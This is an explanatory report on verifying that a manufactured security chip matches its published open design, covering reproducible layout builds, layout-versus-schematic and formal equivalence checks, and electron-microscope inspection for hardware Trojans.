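# Checking that a manufactured security chip matches its published open design

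## What does it mean for a chip to match its published design?

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, the electrical switches that do the computing, under several layers of metal wiring. A security chip is built to hold secret cryptographic keys and use them, for example to sign a statement about which software a computer is running. Whoever controls the chip can forge the signatures, so its users have good reason to ask what is inside. Some makers therefore publish an open design, which lets anyone read and audit the chip's source code and, ideally, the more detailed files derived from it.

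But an audit of those files applies to the user's chip only if the factory built what the files describe. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a research agenda for secure processors, calls the missing step "proof of fabrication", which means showing that a given chip corresponds to a given design.

### From source code to packaged chip

*ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, contains a circuit small enough to follow all the way from published design to finished chip. It has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and one output, F. F is 0 when A and B are both 1, or when C and D are both 1. Otherwise F is 1.

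Designers write a chip's source code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, at the register-transfer level (RTL). The code describes how data moves between the chip's registers, which are small storage elements, and which logical operations happen on the way. The design company holds this code as a plain text file. Large designs usually include blocks from other companies, which the design company may have no right to publish.

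A synthesis program then turns the source into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) compare this step to compiling software in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*. The program picks its gates from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements for one particular manufacturing process. Many libraries have a single eight-transistor cell for exactly this function, so the line of code can become one cell and five named wires. Two AND gates and a NOR gate would behave identically but look quite different, so an inspector can't tell from the source alone what to expect under a microscope. The netlist is also a text file, held by the design company or an outside design house it has hired. Engineers also add scan chains, test wiring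 that links the registers so that a tester can load known patterns and read out the results.

During placement and routing, software places the cell for F on a grid among thousands of others and connects it with wires in the metal layers above. Vias, which are vertical metal contacts, join one layer to the next. Filler cells, which contain no logic, take up unused space. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII.

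To draw a layout, designers need the process design kit (PDK) of the foundry, the company that will make the chip. The kit contains the rules, models and cell data for the foundry's process, and most foundries keep it confidential. Their nondisclosure agreements also cover layouts drawn with the kit, as Flashbots explain, so a design company often isn't allowed to show its layout to anyone. Many "open" chips are therefore only partly open. On the Baochip-1x, according to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, everything that can compute on data is available for inspection, but other parts are closed.

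The foundry receives the layout, adapts it for manufacture, and either makes masks from it or has an outside mask house make them. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer and prints it on every wafer. A wafer is a disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. Wafers move through the factory in batches called lots, a word also used for finished chips delivered together. The cell for F is now a physical patch of silicon. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) gives the height of one common type of logic gate in a 28-nanometre process as 0.8 micrometres, about a hundredth of the width of a human hair.

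Sawing the wafer produces dies, each the piece of silicon for one chip. The foundry or an assembly firm puts the die into a package with electrical contacts, and someone tests it, loads any data it needs and ships it. Flashbots counts as many as 10 parties with access to the chip during these last steps. The buyer receives a small component whose label is poor evidence of what is inside. Huang, a hardware engineer, once dissolved the casings of microSD cards labelled with the same brand and capacity and found a great variety of chips.

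### Soundness and conformity

A buyer can doubt whether a chip's design is sound, whether the layout follows from the source, and whether the silicon follows from the layout. Auditors who read the source work on the first question. Conformity, the match between a chip and its published design, covers only the other two, so a chip can conform perfectly to a bad design.

Synthesis, placement and routing, the steps between the published source and the factory, all depend on large programs, most of them closed-source. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) includes a malicious design tool among the ways to insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Such a tool would produce a bad chip even if the source were clean and the factory honest.

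There is a case for worrying about the design's soundness first. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rate the threat of a Trojan from 0 to 10. The rating is 10 when the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that integrates bought-in blocks all conspire. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to hide a Trojan behind an extremely rare input, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. The ratings show only the order of severity.

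Publishing the design probably narrows that difference. Outsiders can search the source for a Trojan inserted by the designer, but a dishonest manufacturer can study the same source. According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, the effort of a well-aimed attack depends on how much reverse engineering the attacker must do to understand the target. An open design removes most of that work. As a design becomes more open and better audited, a larger share of the remaining risk is that the manufactured chip doesn't match it.

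### Who might make a change

A typical Trojan has a trigger, which detects some rare event, and a payload, which then does the damage. Suppose the signal F controls access to a secret key, and a value of 0 allows access. A few extra gates could detect one particular number elsewhere on the chip and force F to 0 when it appears. The chip would behave correctly in every ordinary test.

As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed Trojan outside research, though they add that a company that found one might well not disclose it. Because they have no record of attacks to study, researchers describe adversaries by what each could do.

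The weakest attacker alters the layout file on its way to the foundry, by intercepting the transfer or breaking into the portal where customers submit their files. This attacker can make only changes that normal production will accept. If the foundry is honest, comparing the file it received with the file the designers sent exposes the tampering.

An employee inside the foundry can act after that comparison, though how much one person could do there is disputed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the files could replace a standard cell with another from the same library, and that the change would go through production undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an interviewee with manufacturing experience who said that many people in the company would by default learn of a change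 to an existing chip's masks, because such changes need software-enforced approvals and several sign-offs. Both accounts may be right, because a change to a chip already in production can be compared with an approved earlier version, which doesn't exist if the swap is made before the first masks. But the second account rests on one interview, and foundries' internal controls are hard to judge from outside.

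If a whole foundry is cheating, it doesn't need to hide changes from its own staff. It can sign its own approvals, use altered masks for only some wafers, or change the doping (the traces of other elements that give each region of silicon its electrical behaviour) without altering any visible shape. However, Trippel and colleagues point out that customers would readily notice a larger chip, so added circuitry has to fit into empty space. Moving other cells to make space could disrupt the circuit's timing and delay a delivery that is usually due within three months.

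Someone who swaps finished chips is not bound even by those limits. *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, lists couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers among the people who could do this, along with any customer who buys a product, tampers with it and returns it in its original box. The replacement can come from a different layout or foundry, and none of the earlier checks were done on it. Sisejkovic and colleagues do not rank this attack so high. They score a swap 2.5 for effort and 2 for impact, against 1.5 and 4 for a foundry employee who manipulates the layout, partly because the swapper has no direct access to the design. An open design largely removes that handicap, though the swapper still needs someone to manufacture a convincing substitute.

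These people can also work together. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which an insider reveals that a processor is meant for an aircraft, the design house adds a Trojan that listens for a radio signal, the assembly firm hides an antenna in the package, and an employee of the aircraft builder installs the chip.

### Why every result has limits

No check can rule out every change by every adversary. Each check measures only certain things, such as the shapes on certain layers down to a certain size, or the chip's outputs for certain inputs. An adversary who fully controls production and knows what the inspectors measure can make a change that those measurements miss. Dorschel and colleagues write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an essentially unrestricted attacker, so they study one class of change, the replacement of a standard cell with another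 from the same library. Trippel and colleagues study the addition of cells and wires. In 2019 they knew of no Trojan that worked by substitution or removal and was both stealthy and controllable. Seven years later, Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated a stealthy Trojan built by substitution, a backdoor in the Ibex processor that gives a program privileges it should not have.

"This chip matches its layout" is shorthand for a fuller claim that specifies the class of change checked for, the smallest size covered, the layers examined, and the probability that the check would have caught such a change. A list of classes that looked complete a few years ago may now be missing some.

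Even within its class, a check makes two kinds of error. A false negative is a real change that the check misses, and a false positive is an unchanged part that it flags. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, researchers compared microscope images of four chips with their layouts. They missed three of 40 changes and wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells. Stricter settings usually reduce one kind of error and increase the other. False positives take labour, since someone has to look at each flagged cell and decide whether it shows dirt or sabotage, but false negatives are worse because nobody knows to look at those cells.

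### What publication adds, and the gap it leaves

Without a published layout, an inspector can compare chips with one another or with a golden chip, a reference chip known to be good. This works against an adversary who tampers with a few units, but it fails if the foundry built the same Trojan into all of them, because the chips then match and the supposed golden chip is bad too. Flashbots concludes that the reference has to be traceable to a design people can audit. A golden layout, the trusted layout against which inspectors compare a manufactured chip, can meet this requirement if someone has shown that it follows from the source. If the layout is also public, anyone can run the comparison without needing the manufacturer's permission or relying on an inspector the manufacturer chose. Huang adds that with an open design, inspectors know what they are looking at and which features to look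 for.

Publishing a design achieves little by itself, however, according to the bunnie studios essay. Even the complete mask set of a modern processor would be meaningless without a practical way to compare it with the chip in one's possession. Software users can check their copy of a program by computing a hash, a short string that changes drastically if a single character of the program changes, and comparing it with the published value just before they run the program. Experts can audit one copy, and their verdict then applies to every copy with the same hash.

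A chip has no equivalent of the hash that lets users check a software file against a published version. To inspect a chip closely, a laboratory delayers it, removing its layers one by one, and images each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which resolves details of a few nanometres. This destroys the chip, so the chip tested is never the one used, a problem security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use. The result applies to other chips only through a statistical argument about the batch. Methods that leave the chip intact may still have this gap. If the instrument is in a distant laboratory, the result is reliable only if nobody could have exchanged the chip after the test, and Huang warns of an "evil courier" on the return journey.

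Checking a security chip against its design is hardest when rival states have to trust the same chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes adding mechanisms to AI processors that would verify compliance with international agreements, and says these should be fully open source and resistant to tampering even by states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state may try to plant a backdoor during production. The checks must therefore account for an adversary with a whole foundry and a government behind it. Neither side can take the other's golden chip or laboratory report on trust, and a false positive may lead to an accusation of cheating. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, and each relied on its own domestic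 chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds no single countermeasure sufficient and argues for several layers of them, with the strongest assurance for the most critical chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to monitor AI hardware without mutually trusted chips or deep inspection of silicon, though it requires guards, access controls and inspectors who check that the devices are wired correctly.

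## Can outsiders rebuild the layout from the published source?

The step from source to layout happens in software, so outsiders can check it without a laboratory or even a chip. They download the published source, run the same design tools with the same settings and PDK, and see whether they get the layout that the designers sent to the foundry. In a reproducible build the two files are bit-for-bit identical, which anyone can confirm by comparing hashes. A match shows that the published source produces this layout, but not that the manufactured chip matches it.

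Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, urge hardware projects to adopt this discipline from software. In their scheme, the build system hashes every input to a build, including the tools' environment and the build instructions, and every output. They tried it on CVA6, an open processor core, using Guix, a package manager designed for reproducible software, and got a reproducible set of tests and simulations. They leave placement and routing for future work.

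### Why two honest builds can differ

Open tools now cover the whole path from source to layout. Yosys synthesizes the design, OpenROAD places and routes it, and Magic and KLayout write the layout file. LibreLane runs these tools in sequence. FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025) presents it as the successor to OpenLane, which needed one configuration file and no human intervention. Although little is left to human judgement, several things can still make the layout file differ from one run to the next.

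Placement programs search through an enormous number of possible arrangements, and many make random choices along the way. These choices come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, known as the seed, so publishing the seed is often enough to let outsiders reproduce a placement, but not always. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a comparison of placement programs, describes one program that gave exactly the same result whenever the seed, machine and software environment were the same. Another, based on machine learning, could settle on a placement in one run and fail to do so in the next, even with all three unchanged.

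Programs that divide their work among several processor cores can also vary, because the cores may finish in a different order each time and an early difference affects everything after it. EEJournal (2008) found only anecdotal evidence of this in layout tools. *Non-determinism with OpenROAD*, a discussion on the Yosys user forum, documents a different cause of variation, in which two runs on the same computer with the same input diverged during synthesis. Sorting the circuit's modules before the affected step removed the difference, but one participant objected that this hid the fault without fixing it. The developers traced the fault to a set of modules that the program kept in order of their memory addresses, which can change from run to run.

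Rebuilding the layout also requires the right tool versions. Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one shared chip, tells users who want to build a layout at home to install LibreLane 3.0.14 for the SkyWater and GlobalFoundries kits and 3.1.0.dev4, a development version, for IHP's. The exact version matters because the tools keep changing. The FOSSi Foundation (2026) updated tools "across the board" in LibreLane 3.0, and a newer placement program will often put some cells in different places.

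Other differences have nothing to do with the circuit. A GDSII file records when a program wrote it, so two identical layouts made a minute apart have different hashes. A build script in the SkyWater PDK (2021) clears these timestamps. Tiny Tapeout's later chips also carry a small read-only memory that, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Chip ROM*, holds the identifier of the source version used to make the chip. The identifier helps anyone holding the chip find its source, although a counterfeiter could copy it. But because each saved version has a new identifier, even correcting a typo in a comment changes the layout.

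Manual edits are the hardest part of a layout to reproduce. According to the build notes for an early Tiny Tapeout chip, someone copied and pasted in the power rings, the metal loops that distribute the supply voltage. An outsider who runs the scripts will not get those rings unless the designers also publish the edited piece.

The usual remedy is to pin the tools by fixing the exact version of every program and library. LibreLane does this with Nix, a utility that recreates the same software environment on different computers. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* describes another way, a container that packages the pinned programs together. Neither method would have fixed the Yosys fault, since every copy of the pinned software would have included it. Designers also have to publish their seeds and convert the finished file to a canonical form, with timestamps cleared and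 shapes in a fixed order, before they hash it.

Rebuilding the layout is harder with closed tools, because an outsider needs a licence for the right version and can't inspect the code to find out why two runs differ. Designers still have reasons to use them. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), which describes a family of processors with open source code, says that commercial tools "clearly outperform" the open ones the designers could have used.

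### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent rebuild of a manufactured chip's layout with a matching hash.

Basilisk, a processor from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna that can run Linux, is a good candidate for an outside rebuild because its designers used the open tools Yosys and OpenROAD and the open PDK of IHP, a German research institute with its own chip factory. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Basilisk* that a fully open flow lets third parties reproduce the final layout and audit every step, but they report no case of this happening. Their figures give some idea of the computing a rebuild would need. After they improved Yosys, synthesis took 2.2 hours and 75 gigabytes of memory, down from 5.4 hours and 217 gigabytes. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) describe the manufactured chip in *Basilisk* as a substantial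 design, measuring 34 square millimetres and running at 62 megahertz at its normal voltage.

Tiny Tapeout's shared chips would be an even easier test, since their source, tools and layouts are public. It is reasonable to expect that open tools can reproduce a whole chip's layout hash for hash, but this remains unconfirmed until someone publishes a result.

### Comparing layouts that are not identical

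If the hashes differ, the designers and the outsider need to know whether the difference matters. Three checks can help, each more tolerant than a hash. The circuit from the previous section, whose output F is 0 when A and B are both 1 or C and D are both 1, is small enough to show what each would catch. Suppose the published layout uses a single cell for F, and the rebuilt one differs in one of these ways:

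| Difference in the rebuilt layout | Hash | Geometric XOR | Layout versus schematic | Formal equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later timestamp | differs | matches | matches | matches |
| One wire drawn as two touching rectangles | differs | matches | matches | matches |
| Same cell, 10 micrometres to the left, with longer wires | differs | differs | matches | matches |
| Two AND gates and a NOR gate in place of the single cell | differs | differs | differs | matches |
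| Wires B and C swapped | differs | differs | differs | differs |

A geometric XOR lays one layout over the other and keeps only the areas that exactly one of them covers. If nothing is left on any layer, the two layouts have the same shapes, even if the files describe them differently. If a wire is 10 micrometres long in one layout and 10.2 in the other, a sliver 0.2 micrometres long remains. LibreLane makes this comparison in every build. As OCDCpro's *Step VIII — GDS Export* explains, Magic and KLayout each write the layout and KLayout then compares the two results, which guards against a fault in either program's output. XOR is little help in comparing two separate placements of the same circuit, because if many cells have moved, nearly everything shows up as a difference.

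Layout-versus-schematic comparison (LVS) checks how a layout's parts are connected, regardless of their positions. A program identifies the transistors or cells and their connections from the shapes in the layout, then compares this extracted netlist with the one that synthesis produced. Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4* places LVS near the end of LibreLane's final checks. For F, the extracted netlist should contain one cell with A and B on one pair of inputs and C and D on the other. Swapping B and C would therefore cause a mismatch, even though moving the cell would not.

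A pass shows that the layout implements the netlist. But the extraction follows rules supplied with the PDK, and if it treats each standard cell as a closed box, it will miss changes inside the cell. Outsiders can also extract a netlist when the designers have published none. The trading firm Jane Street made this a public puzzle in August 2026. Its *Results from the ASIC puzzle* recounts that readers received the layout of a small chip, without a netlist or signal names, and had to work out what the chip did.

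Formal equivalence checking tests whether the netlist is faithful to the source, which LVS does not do. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a survey, describes the standard construction. The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ. An OR gate combines the XOR results, so the whole circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two designs disagree somewhere. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it proves none exists, the designs behave identically for every possible input.

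In symbols, the source gives

F = NOT((A AND B) OR (C AND D)).

The version with three gates computes X = A AND B and Y = C AND D, then F′ = NOT(X OR Y). Substituting X and Y gives back the first formula, so F XOR F′ is always 0 and the solver reports that the circuits are equivalent. With B and C swapped, the circuit computes

F″ = NOT((A AND C) OR (B AND D)).

When A and B are 1 and C and D are 0, F is 0 but F″ is 1, and the solver returns this input as a counterexample. The two circuits disagree on four of the 16 possible inputs, so a single random test would miss the fault three times out of four. Trying all 16 is easy, but a circuit with 128 inputs has more combinations than any computer could try. The solver avoids trying them all by analyzing the formula.

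Formal equivalence checking ignores timing and whether the chip leaks its keys through variations in power consumption. It can also be too lenient where the source leaves behaviour unspecified, for example in a state that a controller should never reach. Synthesis may choose any behaviour there that saves gates. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) reports that Yosys introduced additional unspecified transitions in two of 11 test designs, one of them an encryption circuit. An attacker might use such a transition to trigger a Trojan, and a checker that accepts any behaviour there would pass it.

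*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small processor that AI agents designed under Hickey's direction for a Tiny Tapeout chip. The agents used SAT-based equivalence checks to connect the source with the netlist. The final layout has 43,884 cells, of which 32,672 are filler and other cells without logic. Of the remaining 11,212, the tools added 2,611 to repair timing and 214 to distribute the clock signal, which together make up a quarter of the logic cells. These added cells don't appear in the source code. Only 1,443 cells kept a name that ties them to a part of the source, so an inspector can't look up most of the rest by name.

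Extra gates in a layout are normal, so what matters is whether they change what the circuit does. Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) and formal equivalence checks can together establish this from source to layout, even if two builds never produce the same file. For a security chip, showing equivalence is probably more practical than reproducing the file exactly, although a layperson can check a matching hash far more easily.

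### Where the public files end

Outsiders can rebuild the layout only if they have the process design kit (PDK). According to the FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library*, LibreLane supports three open PDKs: SkyWater's for 130 nanometres, GlobalFoundries' for 180 and IHP's for 130. With these, anyone can obtain the drawings of the standard cells, place them, and publish the complete layout.

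These processes are decades behind the most advanced ones. They can produce a chip that protects keys and checks signatures, but not a competitive AI processor. Open tools do work on newer processes. *The OpenROAD Project* reports that a layout met all the drawing rules of a GlobalFoundries 12-nanometre process in July 2020. The obstacle is that the kit is confidential, and *Toward Open-Source Chiplets* concludes that designers can't remove this obstacle themselves because the advanced foundries would have to publish their kits.

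Openness can also be partial. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a simple flexible chip whose designers did all the layout work with open tools. They had to use commercial programs for the final checks, including LVS, because the foundry's rule files did not yet exist in an open form. An outsider using only open tools could therefore have repeated the design without being able to repeat those checks.

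With a closed PDK, the file that the design company sends may not contain the whole chip layout. Foundries and cell suppliers often provide only the outline of a cell or memory block and the positions of its contacts, then insert the full drawing after they receive the design. An outsider who rebuilds such a layout gets the same outlines, without the circuitry inside them. These gaps matter in a security chip because the memories may well hold its keys.

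The design company can partly work around the secrecy by publishing a hash of its layout without the layout itself. Auditors who have signed the foundry's nondisclosure agreement can then rebuild the file and confirm that its hash matches. The public has to trust the auditors, so several auditors chosen by parties with opposed interests are better than one. The auditors can't check blocks that the foundry inserts later unless they receive those too.

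Even with an open PDK, the foundry changes the layout before it makes masks. It may add fill, small pieces of metal with no electrical function, to areas with few wires, because polishing leaves a layer flat only if the metal is spread fairly evenly. It may also apply optical corrections. Light blurs very small shapes, rounding their corners and shortening the ends of lines, so the foundry distorts the mask pattern to make the printed shape match the designer's layout. The mask data and the submitted layout will therefore have different hashes, even if everyone is honest.

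Fill is easy to see on a finished chip. A designer with a circuit on the fourth Tiny Tapeout chip photographed the silicon to compare it with the public layout (Zeptobars, *TT04*, 2024). Power lines and fill covered so much of the top metal that few details were visible.

To verify the masks, auditors would need the foundry's modified files. They could subtract the submitted layout from these files and check the differences. Any added fill should connect to nothing, and corrections should shift edges only slightly. But foundries tend to treat their correction recipes as trade secrets, so the files are hard for outsiders to get. Auditors could instead compare the silicon directly with the submitted layout, allowing for rounded corners and unconnected metal. The submitted layout, which is the last file in the chain that outsiders can rebuild, would then serve as the golden layout.

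### If the design tool is corrupt

A matching hash does not rule out a Trojan inserted by the synthesis program, because everyone who runs that program gets the same Trojan and the same hash. Pinning the tools makes such a misleading match more likely, since everyone then runs the same bad copy.

Attackers could compromise a chip design through its design tools in many ways. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, examined the software that open design tools are built from. More than 90% of the functions in the Yosys program file came from third-party libraries, and some of the libraries these tools use had not been updated for over a decade. The researchers combined known kinds of attack on software with known kinds of attack on chip designs to derive 717 possible attack paths, and rated 60 as highly feasible. Most of these paths exist only in their model, so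 the total is a better guide to how much needs defending than to how many attacks would succeed. But they also carried out three attacks on an open design flow, and one compromised the integrity of the design.

One response is to make the tools themselves reproducible. Reproducible Builds' *klayout* records that the KLayout program passed the project's test in August 2025. The test rebuilds software for the Debian operating system and compares the copies bit for bit. Reproducibility protects against a program file that someone altered after compilation. Malicious code in the tool's source would still pass the test, though auditors could look for it there.

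The stronger response is to rebuild the layout with independent tools, which is feasible on an open PDK. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), a comparison of chip designs for particle physics, put identical source descriptions through open and commercial tools on IHP's kit. But the two layouts will differ almost everywhere, even without tampering. Scheffler and colleagues' best open-tool results were within 50% of a commercial program's on logic area and delay. That is respectable engineering, but layouts that differ this much won't match in a hash or XOR comparison.

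An outsider can check the golden layout without relying on the tools that built it, by extracting its netlist with one program and proving the netlist equivalent to the source with another. A Trojan inserted during synthesis then passes only if the attacker has also corrupted the checking programs to overlook that change. This is much harder than corrupting one tool, especially if the attacker doesn't know which checkers people will use.

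Making the checks independent takes some care. In Hickey's project, Yosys performed the equivalence checks, but LibreLane also uses Yosys for synthesis, so a corrupt copy could have passed its own faulty output. Tools with different names can also share code. Hashmat and colleagues found the same logic library, CUDD, in both Yosys and OpenSTA, a program that checks timing. Having several checkers still helped Hickey. Three different AI agents had built the three checkers that covered the hardware, and the checkers disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them.

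Rebuilding the layout doesn't require destroying a chip, and a machine with enough memory for Basilisk's synthesis costs far less than a microscope laboratory. Once the designers have published working scripts, each further rebuild mostly takes machine time. The labour goes into preparing those scripts, which means removing every manual step and tracking down faults like the one in Yosys. Independent checking also requires explaining each disagreement between programs. On a closed process, the auditors also need licences and the foundry's permission, which it can refuse.

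## What does comparing microscope images with the layout detect?

Inspectors compare the golden layout with images of the silicon. Optical microscopes can't resolve the smallest shapes on a modern chip, so inspectors use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. They first have to remove everything that covers the shapes they want to image.

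### Preparing and photographing the chip

Most chips come in plastic packages, which laboratories usually dissolve in acid, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Laboratories often then cut straight through one chip, only to see how thick its layers are and what they are made of. They use this information to decide how to remove the layers from the next chip.

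The standard cells lie at the bottom of the chip, with the metal wiring above them. Inspectors can see the cells from the back by removing the silicon underneath, which takes one round of preparation and one set of images. To see the wiring as well, they have to delayer the chip from the front.

Inspectors working from the back of the chip can tell whether a cell of the right type sits where the layout puts the small circuit for F, with its inputs A to D. But if someone has swapped wires B and C in the metal above, every cell still looks right, and only an inspection of the wiring would reveal the change.

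Imaging only the transistor layer makes inspection much cheaper. Courbon (2019), in *Practical Partial Hardware Reverse Engineering Analysis*, rated it the cheapest of four techniques. It could also cover a chip's whole surface, whereas the X-ray and ion-beam methods in the comparison could cover at most hundreds of cubic micrometres.

For *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) inspected four chips from the back and published their images and software. They milled each chip open, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed layer in small tiles, since a scanning electron microscope can't capture a whole chip at the resolution needed. Ruhr University Bochum reports that the mosaic of one 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images. The microscope took about 23 hours to capture them, or 20 seconds per image.

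Neighbouring image tiles overlap by 10%. A stitching program finds the features that two tiles share in the overlap and shifts the tiles until those features line up. Clean tiles make this easier, but Karadağ and colleagues note that the best microscope settings vary between instruments, even for the same layer of the same chip. Operators have to find the settings by trial and error, and poor settings can spoil many hours of imaging.

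### Deciding whether each cell matches

A program reads the position, size and name of every cell from the GDSII file, then has to find the same places in the mosaic. An image of the back of the chip is a mirror image of the layout, and in one example from Puschner and colleagues it was also rotated by 90 degrees. Stitching errors had also made the mosaic slightly trapezoidal, which the researchers corrected with a perspective transformation, the kind that straightens a photograph of a building taken at an angle. The program could then cut out an image of each cell and label it with its name from the layout.

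Where the layout has a filler cell, the program searches the image for vias, which appear as bright spots. Logic cells contain vias, so spots of the right size suggest that someone has put logic there. Where the layout has a logic cell, the program compares its image with that of another cell with the same name and flags the cell if the two differ too much. Different types of cell can look very alike, so the program can also compare only the vias in the two images.

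The templates came from the inspected chip itself. The team's published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, gives only cell outlines and anonymized names, so the program tests whether all the cells called NAND look alike, without a reference for what a NAND gate should look like. This makes a golden chip unnecessary, but if a foundry altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would still match. The cell drawings in an open PDK can supply the missing reference. Dorschel and colleagues point out that their later detection method, which compares the positions of vias, could take its reference patterns directly from a PDK that shows the vias.

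Comparing cells one at a time is a fairly recent approach. Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues already made the search for Trojans almost automatic in *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (2015). But Dorschel and colleagues describe the early work as comparing one chip with another, or a chip with its layout, without treating standard cells individually. Later researchers used template matching to find the cells in an image, so they could look for replaced cells directly.

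### A blind test on four chips

Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the layouts and the finished chips. Nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files. The inspectors then searched for the differences without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for.

Each file contained ten changes at random positions. Four showed a filler cell where the chip had logic, to simulate a foundry adding a cell. The other six named a different logic cell of the same size, to simulate a replacement. One slide in the team's talk reverses these numbers, but the talk's results and Puschner and colleagues' record of the dataset both give four and six. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3,410,580 cells.

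The results of Puschner and colleagues were as follows:

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
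| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The inspectors found all 16 added cells, with only 21 false positives across the four chips. This helps defenders because a Trojan with its own trigger usually needs extra gates. Replaced cells were harder to detect. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the inspectors did no better than chance at detecting replacements. Replacements also accounted for 496 of the 517 false positives.

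The comparison raised 14 false alarms for every real change it found, even with a false-positive rate of only about 0.015%. If a reviewer needs a minute for each flagged cell, the 28-nanometre chip takes six hours to review, which is manageable next to 36 hours at the microscope. The computing took two to five hours per chip.

Dirt caused some of the false alarms. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum report that debris or dust affected 161 cells, and that a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They suggest working in a clean room and using a microscope built for imaging chips. A careful inspector should count an obscured cell as unexamined, even if a reviewer is sure the obstruction is only dust.

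The result of 37 out of 40 is less reassuring than it looks because the numbers for each chip are small. Even if inspectors find six out of six replaced cells, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes typical replacements, whereas an attacker would look for a pair of cells that are hard to tell apart.

Inspectors don't need to find every altered cell to detect a Trojan. If they miss each one with a probability of 39% and the misses are independent, a Trojan made of five altered cells would escape entirely less than 1% of the time. Independence is doubtful, however, since an attacker who has found one good hiding place will probably use it repeatedly.

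Microscope time limits how large a chip the method can practically inspect. Imaging took about 12 hours per square millimetre for the 65-nanometre chip, 37 for the 28-nanometre chip and 50 for the 40-nanometre chip, so the rate depends on more than the process. At 12 hours per square millimetre, the 34 square millimetres of Basilisk, the Linux-capable processor built with open tools, would take about 17 days. At 37 hours, a chip of 100 square millimetres would occupy one microscope for five months. Faster instruments would shorten these times, but small security chips are much more practical to inspect than large processors.

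### Matching cells by the positions of their vias

Three years later, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a different detector, which reduces each cell to a set of points, one for every via.

For the three larger processes, a simple brightness threshold was enough to find the vias. The 28-nanometre images were too noisy for this, so the researchers used persistence analysis, which treats the image as a landscape where brighter pixels are higher and models a flood slowly draining from it. Peaks emerge as islands and merge with their neighbours as the water falls. An island formed by a via stays separate for a long time, whereas islands formed by noise soon merge with larger ones. Extracting the vias this way took 20 hours on a laptop, compared with one to two and a half hours for the other chips.

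The program next builds a representative, a standard pattern of vias, for each type of cell. It picks 50 copies of the cell at random, lines them up, and keeps only the points that appear in a majority, which excludes a speck of dust on a single copy. An analyst then checks each representative. Fewer than 10% needed correction, and the review took two to four hours per chip. Other inspections of chips that use the same cell library can reuse the checked representatives.

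To compare two patterns, the program slides one over the other until as many vias as possible coincide. Two vias count as matching if they are closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is

score = matched vias ÷ all vias in both cells,

so 1 means that the patterns are identical and 0 that nothing matches.

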